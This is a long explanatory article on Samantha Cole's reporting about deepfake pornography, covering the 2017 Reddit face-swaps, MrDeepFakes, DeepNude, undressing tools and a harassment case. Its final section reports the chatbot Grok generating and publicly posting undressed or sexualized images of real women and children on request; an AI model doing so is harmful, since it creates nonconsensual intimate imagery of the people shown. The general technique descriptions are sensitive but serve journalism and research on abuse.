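# Samantha Cole's deepfake reporting, from Motherboard in 2017 to 404 Media

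## The December 2017 story and what followed on Reddit

Samantha Cole is an American technology journalist who writes about sex, online culture and the platforms that host both. Her article of 11 December 2017 for Motherboard, the technology site of the media company Vice, brought AI face-swapped pornography to wide attention. The word "deepfake" now refers to an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Many deepfakes are also nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images, real or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without the consent of the person shown.

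Cole started in local journalism and freelanced for national outlets, including Popular Science and Fast Company, before joining Motherboard, where she became a senior editor. She published the book *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex* in 2022. Vice filed for bankruptcy the next year, and in August 2023 Cole and three Motherboard colleagues, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox, founded 404 Media, a reporter-owned technology news site.

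### One user and his videos

The tip went to a colleague of Cole's at Vice. In *Subtlefakes*, a 2026 article in 404 Media, the colleague recalls waiting for the train to the office one day in 2017 and getting a Twitter message from someone who had seen a short clip on Reddit, a discussion site where users run their own topic forums, called subreddits. The clip came from the start of a porn video, and the woman in it had the face of the actress Gal Gadot. Cole reported on the subject from that day on.

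The man behind the clip used the name "deepfakes" on Reddit. In *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, Cole (2017) wrote about him and his videos, which by then featured the faces of at least five actresses and singers. He withheld his name to avoid public scrutiny. He described himself as a programmer interested in machine learning who had "found a clever way to do face-swap", and said he was not a professional researcher.

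Face-swapping means replacing the face in an existing video with another person's. His version used a neural network, a program of many small connected calculations that adjusts itself using examples. He took hundreds of pictures of one woman's face and used a computer to make a vast number of distorted copies. He trained the network to turn those copies back into the real face until it did that one task well. Then he gave it a different woman's face, from a porn video. He said "the network will think it's just another distorted image", and so it changed her features into the first woman's. Repeating this for every frame produced a face-swapped video.

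He built this from free, open-source software. He said on Reddit that his algorithm was similar to one by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia that could turn footage of a summer scene into a winter one. Cole did not report that he had used Nvidia's program, and the Nvidia researchers declined to comment on this possible application.

The videos had visible flaws. In the Gadot clip, a box sometimes appeared around the face, and the mouth and eyes didn't quite fit the words. Cole thought the clip seemed believable at a glance but would fool nobody who looked closely. She was alarmed by how little it had taken to make. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told her that a consumer graphics card could do the processing in hours. "This is no longer rocket science," he said. He expected that within a few months people would be unable to tell such forgeries from real footage, and he wanted a loud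 public debate, followed by detection tools and better internet policy.

Cole also asked people in the porn industry about the videos. The performer Grace Evangeline told her that porn stars were used to seeing their work on free sites without their permission, but that this was new because a fake sex scene takes away the celebrity's consent. Alia Janine, who had retired after 15 years in the business, watched the Gadot video and thought it showed a lack of respect for both Gadot and the performer whose body it used. When Cole asked the user about consent, revenge porn and blackmail, he answered that people can use any technology with bad motives, and that it wasn't a bad thing for more average people to take up machine learning research.

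Cole made one brief prediction of her own, writing that it wasn't hard to imagine an amateur programmer making a fake sex tape of someone they wanted to harass.

People have since called several different things in this story "first." Fake celebrity pornography was years old, as Cole pointed out, and so was academic work on altering faces in video. In a 2018 essay for Vice magazine, she claimed "the first in-depth article on the phenomenon" for herself and her editors. The Register, a rival British technology site, supported this in *FYI* in January 2018, writing that Cole had spotted the work first. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) names the user as the first to post one of the videos publicly. That claim covers only videos people had noticed, and others may have made some earlier and kept them private.

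The word "deepfake" also comes from the Reddit user, whose username Cole explained as a play on deep learning, the branch of AI he was using, and fake photos. Her December article uses "deepfakes" only as his username. Complex (2018) reported that by January, Reddit users were calling the videos themselves deepfakes.

### The forum and FakeApp

Cole's December article does not name r/deepfakes, the subreddit that became the centre of the practice, and accounts differ on when it opened. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey for the detection company Deeptrace, gives 2 November 2017 and names the user as its creator. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University gives the same date. According to Motherboard, however, the user posted to r/CelebFakes, an older forum for faked celebrity pictures, and his fans started r/deepfakes in the weeks after the December article.

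The November date seems more likely. The Register, writing in late January while the forum was still up, said it had appeared two months earlier, which is also before Cole's article. Both versions could still be partly right, since a forum can exist for weeks before many people visit it, and Cole remembered that in December the man's work was popular only on the celebrity-picture forum. Nobody disputes that the forum grew. In January, Complex reported over 15,000 subscribers and The Register more than 17,000. On 7 February, there were close to 90,000.

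Cole's second article, "We Are Truly Fucked: Everyone Is Making AI-Generated Fake Porn Now", appeared on 24 January 2018. It focused on FakeApp, a desktop program that another Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", had written for people who couldn't code. Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018) covered her findings at length, including that thousands of people were now making the videos and that the fakes were getting harder to spot. FakeApp's maker told Motherboard that he hoped to reduce the whole process to pressing one button.

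The article also confirmed Cole's prediction, about six weeks after she made it. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reported that Motherboard had found people using the app to make videos of women they knew, with photographs from the women's social media accounts. Until then, the known targets had been famous. This change mattered most because a former classmate usually doesn't have the lawyers and publicist that a film star has.

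"Everyone" was an exaggeration, since the program still needed a suitable graphics card, many pictures of the target and hours of processing. Cole herself later wrote that everyone could do it but not everyone would. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, made the point more carefully when she told Motherboard that convincing fakes had existed before, but now anybody could have them, or soon would be able to.

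### The bans

Other companies acted before Reddit did. Discord, a chat service, had closed a deepfakes channel by 30 January, according to Sophos News' *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord* (2018). The next day, The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported removals at Gfycat, which hosted many of the clips. Twitter and Pornhub announced bans within about a week.

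Reddit already let anyone request the removal of sexual images posted without their consent, a policy it adopted after hackers stole nude pictures of celebrities and users shared them on the site. Sophos News complained that Reddit had not yet applied this policy to deepfakes. Some members of r/deepfakes thought they were safe because other companies hosted the videos and Reddit held only the links.

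Reddit shut r/deepfakes at about 1 p.m. Eastern time on 7 February 2018. It had split an existing rule in two, with one part on involuntary pornography and the other on sexual content involving minors. It used the new wording to close older forums as well, including r/CelebFakes, where people had for years pasted famous faces onto porn performers with ordinary photo editing rather than AI. Offshoots that kept to non-sexual face swaps stayed open.

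Reddit's statement referred to a welcoming platform but did not explain what had prompted the change. The BBC, cited in The Week's *Deepfakes*, reported that pressure on Reddit grew after other platforms acted. Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) partly credits Cole's reporting for the bans at Twitter and Reddit. The timing is consistent with this, since platforms did little in the two months after her first article, but the main ones had all acted within two weeks of her second. By then, however, many outlets were covering the story, and her influence can't be separated from theirs.

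Vice noted on the day of the ban that deepfake makers had already set up new Discord channels and websites of their own. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) traces many of them to MrDeepFakes, which billed itself as the largest deepfake community. The earliest specialist deepfake porn site that Ajder and colleagues found dates from February 2018, the month of the ban. By mid-2019 they could identify 20 forums and communities, and the 13 that disclosed their membership had 95,791 members in total. Some people will have joined more than one, but that is roughly the membership of the forum that Reddit had closed, spread over places with less reason than Reddit to care about bad publicity.

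### Women's bodies or fake news

Cole gave her fullest account of what she thought deepfakes meant in a 2018 essay for Vice. She argued that they began as a way for men to do as they liked with women's bodies, and that the press was forgetting this. Coverage had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" to fake presidents and nuclear launches. She wanted people to start with how the technology was first used, though she didn't object to their discussing those other dangers too.

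Cole's evidence came from weeks of watching the forums. Nobody in the videos had agreed to appear in them. Users discussed real women in terms of datasets and training times, and swapped tips when their attempts failed. One woman with a modest YouTube following was close to tears as she told Cole how she had found out about the videos. Her middle-school-age viewers had come across them and wanted to know if it was her. Cole connected the forums to other male-dominated online spaces, including those of pickup artists and incels (men who blame women for their lack of a sex life), where a sense of entitlement to women goes unchallenged.

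Cole is plainly right about the origins, but her view of the makers' psychology is more open to argument. She described them as men who "see no harm" in treating women as images, yet one forum member, whose defence of the practice Sophos News reprinted, had admitted that what they did was "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding" to the women. He carried on despite knowing this, which is arguably worse than the obliviousness Cole alleged.

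Cole's own reporting had never been only about sex. Her first article warned of a world full of believable videos of people "doing and saying things they never did", and in an interview in KQED's *Deepfakes* in February 2018 she named politicians among the easy targets. Still, her complaint about everyone else had some basis. *Conjecturing fearful futures*, a study of English-language news stories from January 2018 to July 2019, found journalists worrying that deepfakes were the next stage of fake news, and about their own place in a world where people can't trust video. The study focused on that theme by design, so it doesn't show how much of the coverage left sex out.

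People often pair Cole's claim with a stronger one, that deepfakes are mostly used for harassment. Her colleague Joseph Cox made that claim at Motherboard in 2019, citing the Deeptrace survey. Ajder and colleagues had found that pornography made up 96% of all deepfake videos online, and that figure became the most famous in the field.

That count covered videos on public websites in June and July 2019. Of the 14,678 videos, 13,254 were on specialist deepfake porn sites and 802 on mainstream porn sites, leaving about 600 of every other kind. The researchers may have missed many harmless or political deepfakes, because they left out Reddit and looked mainly at YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes. Searching YouTube for the word had returned too many videos *about* deepfakes. They also didn't count still images, or anything in private chats or phone calls. And 99% of the people in the porn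 videos worked in entertainment, so the count is very limited evidence about the private women Cole had begun to worry about.

Still, Cox was right about 2019. A gap of 14,000 to 600 is hard to explain by the survey's method alone, and the same survey offered little evidence of political deepfakes. Its two leading political cases, from Gabon and Malaysia, involved videos that people had denounced as deepfakes but in which experts found no sign of manipulation.

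The picture for 2025 and 2026 is different and less clear. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports a count by the company Surfshark of 235 election-related incidents in 46 countries, including 87 in the United States. *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents* (Williams, 2026) reports that the firm identifAI reviewed more than 10,000 incidents of all kinds from January 2020 to March 2026 and classed 24.6% as political manipulation. Fraud hardly figured in 2017, but Resemble AI's *2025 Deepfake Threat Report* puts documented losses for 2025 at over $1.28 billion.

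On those figures, deepfakes can no longer be described as 96% pornographic, but the figures don't show that harassment has shrunk, because they measure press attention. Resemble AI drew its 1,567 incidents from news coverage, as Voronoi (2026) explains, and ranked the types by "reach", meaning the potential audience of that coverage. On this measure political disinformation scored 41.2 billion in 2025 and NCII 37.9 billion, with child sexual abuse material listed separately at 22.1 billion. Each of these numbers is several times the world's population. News coverage misses a fake of a nurse shared in a private chat group, which she may not know about herself, but a fake of a president is reported everywhere. Cole's complaint was that the press looks at the wrong deepfakes, and a count based on press coverage can't show whether she was right.

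Counts based on news reports are also unreliable for fraud, because companies that lose money this way have good reason to keep quiet. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* (2026) reports that Resemble AI could verify only $6.95 million in direct losses for the first half of 2026 and found just 15 publicly reported corporate cases.

The two categories also overlap. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union for links to deepfake pornography and found 138 women and nine men, or one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. A sexual fake of a member of parliament is harassment, and it is also political if it makes her reconsider standing again. Surveys that allow only one category per incident have to count it as either harassment or political.

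A political fake or a fraudulent phone call works only if somebody believes it, but the 2017 videos didn't depend on belief. Cole's colleague writes in *Subtlefakes* that nobody at Motherboard thought Gadot had made a porn film, and that such images do damage whether or not people think they are real. The same article describes newer pictures on X, which are real photographs of actresses altered just enough to make their dress or pose more revealing. The writer thinks these do fool people, which starts to blur the line between degrading a woman and deceiving the public.

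### Did the coverage advertise the technique?

Cole's first article gave the man's username, which was also the forum's name, and listed the software libraries he had used and where he had found his pictures. Anyone who wanted to join in had a fair idea of where to look. The Next Web observed that the trend picked up speed shortly afterwards. The forum grew about fivefold in roughly the two weeks after the FakeApp article. Cole's reporting probably contributed to that growth, but it is hard to tell how much, because FakeApp would have drawn a crowd without Motherboard and dozens of other outlets were writing about it by then.

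The clearest evidence comes from a later story, Cole's June 2019 article on DeepNude, an undressing app that turned an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. So many readers went looking for the app that its servers failed within a day. Its makers claimed 545,162 visits for that month, and Ajder and colleagues think most of the activity probably fell in those 24 hours. The makers then withdrew the app, but copies kept circulating.

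Some readers were angry. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Kelly Ellis, a software engineer, suggested Cole had made something obscure and harmful go viral. Others asked why Motherboard had illustrated the piece with partly censored fake nudes of famous women. The editors removed the pictures and, in a note that The Wire Science reprinted, conceded that they "could do harm to the real people in them".

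Cole replied to the Review that deciding what is newsworthy, what is a bid for attention and what is too small to cover "is our core job as journalists". This holds up as a defence of running the story, because GitHub and Discord banned copies of the app soon afterwards and could hardly have done so without knowing about it. But it doesn't answer Ellis's point about the half a million visits.

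## MrDeepFakes and its closure in May 2025

MrDeepFakes was the best-known website for deepfake pornography. It opened in February 2018, a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes, and closed in May 2025. The front page looked like any free porn site, and visitors could browse the videos by celebrity, category or maker. The site also had a forum where members taught each other how to make deepfakes and where people could pay others to make them.

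### The size of the site and its market

Most of the figures cited about MrDeepFakes come from one study. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, used a program to copy the text of the site's public pages in October and November 2023, including video titles, view counts, forum posts and user profiles. They opened an account to see what an ordinary member saw, but they didn't download any videos or contact anyone.

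Researchers counted 42,986 videos on MrDeepFakes, which showed 3,803 people and had more than 1.5 billion views in total. Only 1,880 users had posted the videos, and 657 of them accounted for over 95% of the total. The site had been fairly quiet until 2021, after which public requests for new videos more than tripled.

Cole gave slightly different numbers in May 2025, in the last part of the 404 Media podcast episode *The Trump Admin's Signal Clone Was Hacked*. She spoke of 4,000 creators and of people paying as much as $1,500 for a video. The first number looks like a slip, since the videos showed nearly 4,000 people, about twice the number of users who posted them. The second is an easy mistake, because Han and colleagues list $1,500 in their introduction as the top of the price range. That figure was an estimate by a moderator who thought AI couldn't produce the scene a buyer wanted and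 advised hiring a film effects artist for "$500 to $1,500 at least".

Ordinary prices were much lower. The researchers found 58 posts with a price that a buyer or seller would accept, and the sellers' average was $87.50. The median wait for a reply was 16 hours for a paid request and five days for a free one.

The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, and people known from Instagram needed at least 100,000 followers to qualify. The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271, or 14%, fell far short of the site's thresholds. The true share of private people may well be higher, because the researchers didn't check those who appeared only once or twice. Two users had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, who had small followings or none. One buyer asked for a video of someone described as the buyer's partner. The moderators left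 the request up, and the buyer later thanked the seller for making the video within a week from just a few photos. Cole had predicted something close to this in 2017.

Some buyers seemed as oblivious to harm as the men Cole had described in 2018. They called the makers artists, or described their request as a favour to other members. Others knew the deepfakes would cause harm. One buyer said they had chosen a woman because she "has a huge ego and maybe this will humble her", and interested sellers replied.

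Han and colleagues could not see private messages, where most haggling took place, or deals that moved to other apps, and they left out non-English discussions. They also couldn't work out what the site earned, because members bought its tokens through an outside cryptocurrency processor. To begin tracing the money, the researchers would have had to buy tokens themselves, which would have funded the site.

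### The forum's legacy

Cole's colleague Emanuel Maiberg argued on the podcast that the forum mattered more than the videos. Its anonymous members developed a free face-swapping program, which he said was for years by far the most popular way to make any kind of deepfake. The research paper that introduced the program credited "Mr. Deepfakes" alongside real academics. When Maiberg asked the academics about this in 2022, they told him the site had provided the space for the work. The same group later produced an offshoot of the program that fraudsters use to change their faces on live video.

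Some of the fraud that now competes with pornography for attention uses tools that came from a pornography forum. This gives some support to Cole's old complaint about coverage that skipped over sex, since anyone who dismissed the forum as seedy would have missed where the tools were coming from.

Neither Cole nor Maiberg thought the closure would change much. Cole pointed out that people no longer needed to commission videos when "middle schoolers are doing it on their phones". She expected the closure to hurt the people who made money from the site. She thought some users would get bored and give up, but most would regroup elsewhere. She saw demand as the real problem, one "that was never really about the platforms". Maiberg quoted Hany Farid, a leading expert on synthetic media, who said the closure was good but "too little, too late". Maiberg added that many of the videos had already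 spread to other websites.

### The hunt for the operator

Cole and Maiberg reported the site's closure in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. Visitors found only a notice, which began "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently." According to the notice, data loss was also to blame, the site would not relaunch, and any site claiming to be a new MrDeepFakes would be fake. Cole and Maiberg wrote that they didn't know which provider had left or why. They also described the person behind the site as still anonymous, although the German news magazine Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified that person as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto.

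That anonymity ended with a joint investigation published on 7 May by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the Danish newspaper Politiken, the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, and Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available data. CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) identified a hospital pharmacist living just outside Toronto and called him "a key person" behind the site. Cole praised the work in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, explaining that the reporters had connected cryptocurrency payments, IP data and usernames from several forums. They then confronted the pharmacist at work and in his car.

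Little of his side of the story is on record. When CBC confronted him, he presumably didn't want to be recorded, and people sharing the encounter online joked that he had suddenly come to believe in consent. CBC News' *GTA pharmacist allegedly behind deepfake porn site now on leave* (2025) reported on 13 May that he was on leave from his job, which he reportedly left soon afterwards. Politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands have called for his extradition.

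It is less clear whether he ran the site alone. The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*, a summary of CBC's findings, describes him as running it. CBC itself calls him a "key person" and Bellingcat (2025) calls him a "major figure", descriptions that do not rule out other operators.

In January 2026, Cole interviewed Kolina Koltai, a Bellingcat researcher who had recently exposed the man behind two other deepfake porn sites. Cole (2026), in *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins (with Kolina Koltai)*, introduces the interview as partly about "why it's up to journalists to find these guys". The MrDeepFakes case fits that description, since reporters publicly identified the man behind it, seven years after the site opened. Action against such sites was becoming less dependent on journalists by June 2026, when American federal authorities seized several of them, according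 to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### Why the site closed

Some accounts credit the journalists with closing the site, while others credit the Take It Down Act, the American law against publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery, which Congress was still considering at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | MrDeepFakes blocks visitors from the United Kingdom, which is planning a law against making such deepfakes |
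| January 2025 | Der Spiegel says it has identified the operator |
| Early April 2025 | The site goes down for about a day, then comes and goes |
| 28 April 2025 | The House of Representatives passes the Take It Down Act |
| Shortly before the closure | Bellingcat approaches the pharmacist for comment |
| 4 or 5 May 2025 | The closure notice appears |
| 7 May 2025 | The four newsrooms publish |
| 19 May 2025 | President Trump signs the Act |

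The published investigation can't have caused the site to close, because it came out two or three days after the closure, but Bellingcat's earlier approach for comment could have. Bellingcat was fairly careful, writing that the closure "seems related to our investigation" because it came so soon after the approach. The group's entry on the Online Journalism Awards' *Bellingcat* page is bolder, stating that the site "shut down permanently after Bellingcat approached him for comment". The timing is right, but most people will read "after" as "because", which benefits an award entry.

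The argument that the law led to the closure also depends on timing. On the podcast, Cole guessed that a service provider might have seen the House vote and started dropping customers that would obviously break the new law. She said she didn't know, and thought it would "probably remain a mystery". NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) mentioned the vote but did not claim that it had caused the closure.

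The early April outage doesn't fit either explanation well. It came weeks before the House vote, although the Senate had passed the bill earlier in the year and a nervous provider could have expected it to become law. The outage may also have come before Bellingcat's approach. Perhaps the site had technical trouble that got worse, which would at least be consistent with the notice.

Cole noticed, however, that the owners didn't move to a more tolerant host, as owners normally do when a host drops a site like this. She wondered if they had kept no backups because the material was so damaging to possess. Exposure may also explain it, since a man who has just had reporters at his workplace has a strong motive not to rebuild, whatever happened to his data. Koltai's experience is consistent with this. 404 Media's *Exposing the People Behind Deepfake Porn Sites with Bellingcat Investigator Kolina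 Koltai* describes her watching sites go down after she exposed the people running them.

The site most likely went offline because a provider left, and stayed offline because its operators faced exposure. Earlier pressure had less effect. The site ran for another four months after Der Spiegel's identification, and the operators responded to the British plans by blocking only Britain. But nobody has named the provider or established why it left, so the law may have influenced its decision. Cole is not neutral here either, since in February 2026 she hosted *Understood* (2026), a CBC podcast series about the hunt for the operator.

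### Where the users went

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for them on three other sites that host sexual deepfakes. Two are large porn forums, which the researchers did not name, and the third is an anonymous message board. For each site, they estimated how busy the deepfake section would have been without the House vote and the closure by blending the activity of the site's other porn sections to closely match the deepfake section in the months before. The estimated effect is the difference between the deepfake section's actual activity and the blend afterwards.

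Activity rose on all three sites. The first forum had 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 111 more people who were new or returning after two months away. The second forum gained 103 posts a week labelled as AI-generated. The message board's section for sexual requests gained about 3,300 posts a week, and in a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a deepfake. The researchers conclude that the two events moved the activity around without reducing it.

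Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are right that there was no general decline, but the evidence that MrDeepFakes users moved to these sites is weaker, because the study counts posts and doesn't track individual users. The first forum is the closest match to MrDeepFakes, since its deepfake section also accepts only well-known people, but the rise there began in mid-March, well before the vote or the closure. They suggest that users anticipated the law, or that a British compliance deadline on 16 March contributed. On the second forum, posts about celebrities fell slightly, if anything. Most of the requests on the message board concerned private people such as wives, classmates and coworkers, who were never the main focus of MrDeepFakes, and the board had also been offline for 11 days just before the vote. A simpler explanation for much of the growth is that AI tools kept getting easier to use. Comparing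 deepfakes with other kinds of porn can't rule that out, since better AI would affect deepfakes most.

The same study casts some doubt on how central MrDeepFakes was. The first forum's deepfake section alone has had 12,151 contributors, over six times as many as Han and colleagues counted on MrDeepFakes, though many of its posts are presumably single images rather than finished videos. Maiberg had said on the podcast that the most advanced abuse had already moved to Telegram, a messaging app, before the site closed. Private groups there are much harder to count than public forums.

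MrDeepFakes seems to have stayed shut. In *New Podcast Alert*, her February 2026 announcement of the CBC series, Cole wrote of "a post-Mr. Deepfakes world" that was still far from free of AI abuse. One episode is about Taylor, who learned at university that someone had made AI images of her. She tracked down the man herself and found his other targets, and her search led her to MrDeepFakes. The site closed too late to help her, and its closure didn't remove copies that people had saved.

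Similar sites stayed online after MrDeepFakes closed. In September 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reported that the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, had seized 12 of them, which together showed about 1,200 people. *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) calls this the largest known seizure of its kind. The 12 sites showed fewer than a third as many people as MrDeepFakes had in 2023.

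## Undressing apps, a harassment case and Grok

In 2017, making a deepfake took hundreds of pictures, a good graphics card and a lot of patience. People without these could later pay someone on MrDeepFakes to make one. DeepNude, an undressing app that went on sale on 23 June 2019, needed one photograph and about 30 seconds.

### DeepNude

Cole wrote about the app three days after it launched, in the Vice article *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. The app ran on an ordinary Windows or Linux computer, took no technical skill to install and worked with one click. The free version put a large watermark over part of the picture. The $50 version only stamped "FAKE" in a corner, which Cole pointed out would be very easy to crop out.

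The developer, who went by the name Alberto, told her he had started from an open-source program written at the University of California, Berkeley, and trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. The app located the clothes, estimated the shape of the body beneath them and drew it in. It worked only on women, and when Motherboard tried a photo of a man, the app gave him a vulva. Alberto said this was because nude photos of women are easier to find online. Cole thought the app ended any pretence that the technology was about something other than "claiming ownership over women's bodies". Her argument is stronger for undressing apps, which have only one use, than for face-swapping, which people also use for jokes and films.

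The headline's "any woman" overstated what the app could do. The fakes were "passably realistic" when the photo was sharp and well lit and showed a woman in a bikini facing the camera, but odd angles and unusual clothing could make the app fail completely. Katelyn Bowden, who ran a group campaigning against revenge porn, saw that it mattered anyway, because a woman could now become a victim "without ever having taken a nude photo".

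Alberto told Cole that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, that his app only made images and didn't send them anywhere, and that somebody else would build one within a year. He withdrew it on 27 June, the day after her article. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," the makers wrote, as quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (Cole, 2019) reported that he also blamed overloaded servers. The main change that week was the publicity, since he had already told Cole that he'd asked himself whether the app could hurt someone, and he had put it on sale anyway.

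The withdrawal did not stop the demand. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), a study for the counter-extremism organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that mentions of "deepnude requests" on the anonymous message board 4chan peaked at 4,705 in the week after the article. In July, the journalism institute Poynter (2019) described the case of Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore who found an old picture of herself on a sex forum, altered to show her naked. The app's code was still available on a popular code-hosting site, and people were copying it, which weakens Alberto's argument that someone else would have made the app.

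### Joanne Chew

Joanne Chew, an actor and artist, sometimes searches for her own name. In 2024, around the release of her film *Dead Wrong*, she found porn videos with her face swapped in and her full name in the titles. Cole followed the case for about a year before publishing *I Want to Make You Immortal* at 404 Media in 2025.

Deepfakes of film stars often come from groups who trade tips and pool their work, but Chew's came mostly from one man, whom Cole calls Ron. By Chew's count, he had an album of over 2,000 items at its peak and several YouTube channels. He also opened Facebook and Instagram accounts to message her. He insulted her and begged her forgiveness, and on one day he both apologised and posted a new video. It is partly an inference that one person did most of this, because other users reposted the videos and Chew couldn't tell whether a later account, which announced Ron's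 suicide and blamed her for it, belonged to him or to a follower.

In August 2024 Chew complained to YouTube about a channel devoted to fakes of her. YouTube replied that it couldn't identify a violation of its privacy guidelines, and gave her links about harassment and copyright complaints. Cole noted that those guidelines clearly forbid AI-made content that looks or sounds like the person complaining. The copyright link was little help, because the rights in a stolen porn video normally belong to whoever filmed it. Chew had also posted a video about the harassment on Instagram, and later that month Ron emptied the channel himself. Calling him out in public seems to have worked better than the complaint, but in November two new YouTube accounts were posting the videos under her full name.

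Chew spent some time reporting the videos herself to sites that are hard to reach and seldom answer. She then got help from Charles DeBarber, an online investigator who had worked with victims of the porn company Girls Do Porn. He sent the sites reports and takedown notices. By the time Cole published, much of the material was gone and a Google search for Chew's name no longer returned porn sites, though some of the videos were still online. The search results may matter most to her, because she takes corporate jobs between acting roles and those employers often run background checks. She had not gone directly to the police, after bad experiences reporting an assault.

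Puglielli and Craanen recommend that platforms use hashing, which means keeping a digital fingerprint of an image and automatically blocking copies that match it. Victims then don't have to find and report every copy. Hashing would have helped Chew against the people who reposted Ron's videos, but much less against Ron, who kept making new ones.

Cole left out Ron's screen names, and 404 Media explained in the article that it didn't want to amplify his accounts. Readers could have searched for the names and found the videos. Cole seems to have learned this caution from the publicity that her 2017 and DeepNude articles gave their subjects, though she doesn't say so.

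A drawback of not identifying him is that any other woman he targeted can't recognise him from the article. Cole also quoted his messages at length, which gave a man who craved attention a much bigger audience. She justified quoting them as a new look into the minds of people who target women this way.

### How people find the tools

In October 2025, Cole covered the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. The researchers began with tools the institute already knew about and used SimilarWeb, a web traffic service, to find related sites. The resulting list of 31 sites had 20.7 million visits in May 2025. The smallest had 375 visits and the largest almost four million.

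The figure counts visits, so it can't show how many people used these sites, how many fake nudes they made or how many women were harmed. Someone who comes back every day for a month counts 30 times, and someone who sees the price and leaves still counts once. The figure does show that the sites were busy, and a separate count suggests they stayed busy. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten of the top undressing sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

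The researchers also searched social media, forums and blogs for mentions of the 31 tools and found 410,592 between June 2020 and July 2025. Just over 70% of them (289,660) were on X. Bots appear to have posted many of these. Puglielli and Craanen noticed accounts with similar usernames posting nearly identical messages, and two bursts of suspected advertising produced about 45,000 mentions, almost a sixth of X's total. For several months after that, posts mainly promoting a single tool kept the count above 10,000 a month.

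So the 70% mostly shows where the tools' sellers advertised, and is much weaker evidence of where people discussed or found them. On Facebook and Instagram, the search covered only public pages, which makes X's share look larger. Some mentions were also hostile, including a spike on Tumblr in early 2023 that came from a post by a woman who had been a victim. Craanen told 404 Media that the automated posts were still worrying because so many of them were likely to attract new users. That is reasonable, but the mention count can't show how many people clicked.

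The Institute for Strategic Dialogue published a follow-up report, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), in July 2026. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises its finding that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to undressing apps between December 2025 and March 2026. The figure counts visits, so the number of people is smaller, but each visit means that somebody followed a link.

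Search engines made the tools even easier to find. The researchers searched for three common terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and every search returned at least one tool in the first 20 results. On Bing, a tool came first all three times. They used one new account in Britain, so results elsewhere may have differed. Cole connected this easy access to cases in schools, including one in Washington state where students used pictures from Instagram to make fake nude images of about seven classmates.

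Even critical publicity can make things worse. When the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on one undressing app in August 2021, Google searches for it jumped. That app is gone, but an identical replacement works, and sellers use the names of defunct apps as hashtags to attract people looking for them. One still advertises by asking whether people remember DeepNude. This is good evidence that campaigners and politicians, as well as journalists, should avoid naming working tools.

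### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, so users there can ask it to alter a picture without looking for a separate tool. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

In *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), written for 404 Media in the first week of January, Cole called this "an escalation of the way it's always been". She argued that sharing such images is much the same behaviour as sharing stolen nudes, and that society's view of it had barely changed since 2017, though the industry was bigger than ever.

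She is right about the behaviour, but Grok differed from DeepNude in an important way because it published the pictures it made, sometimes under the woman's own post. Alberto could at least say that DeepNude didn't send its pictures to anyone. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, said earlier tools had never had such "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

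*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), describes the two estimates that provide most of what is known about the scale. Requests began rising sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

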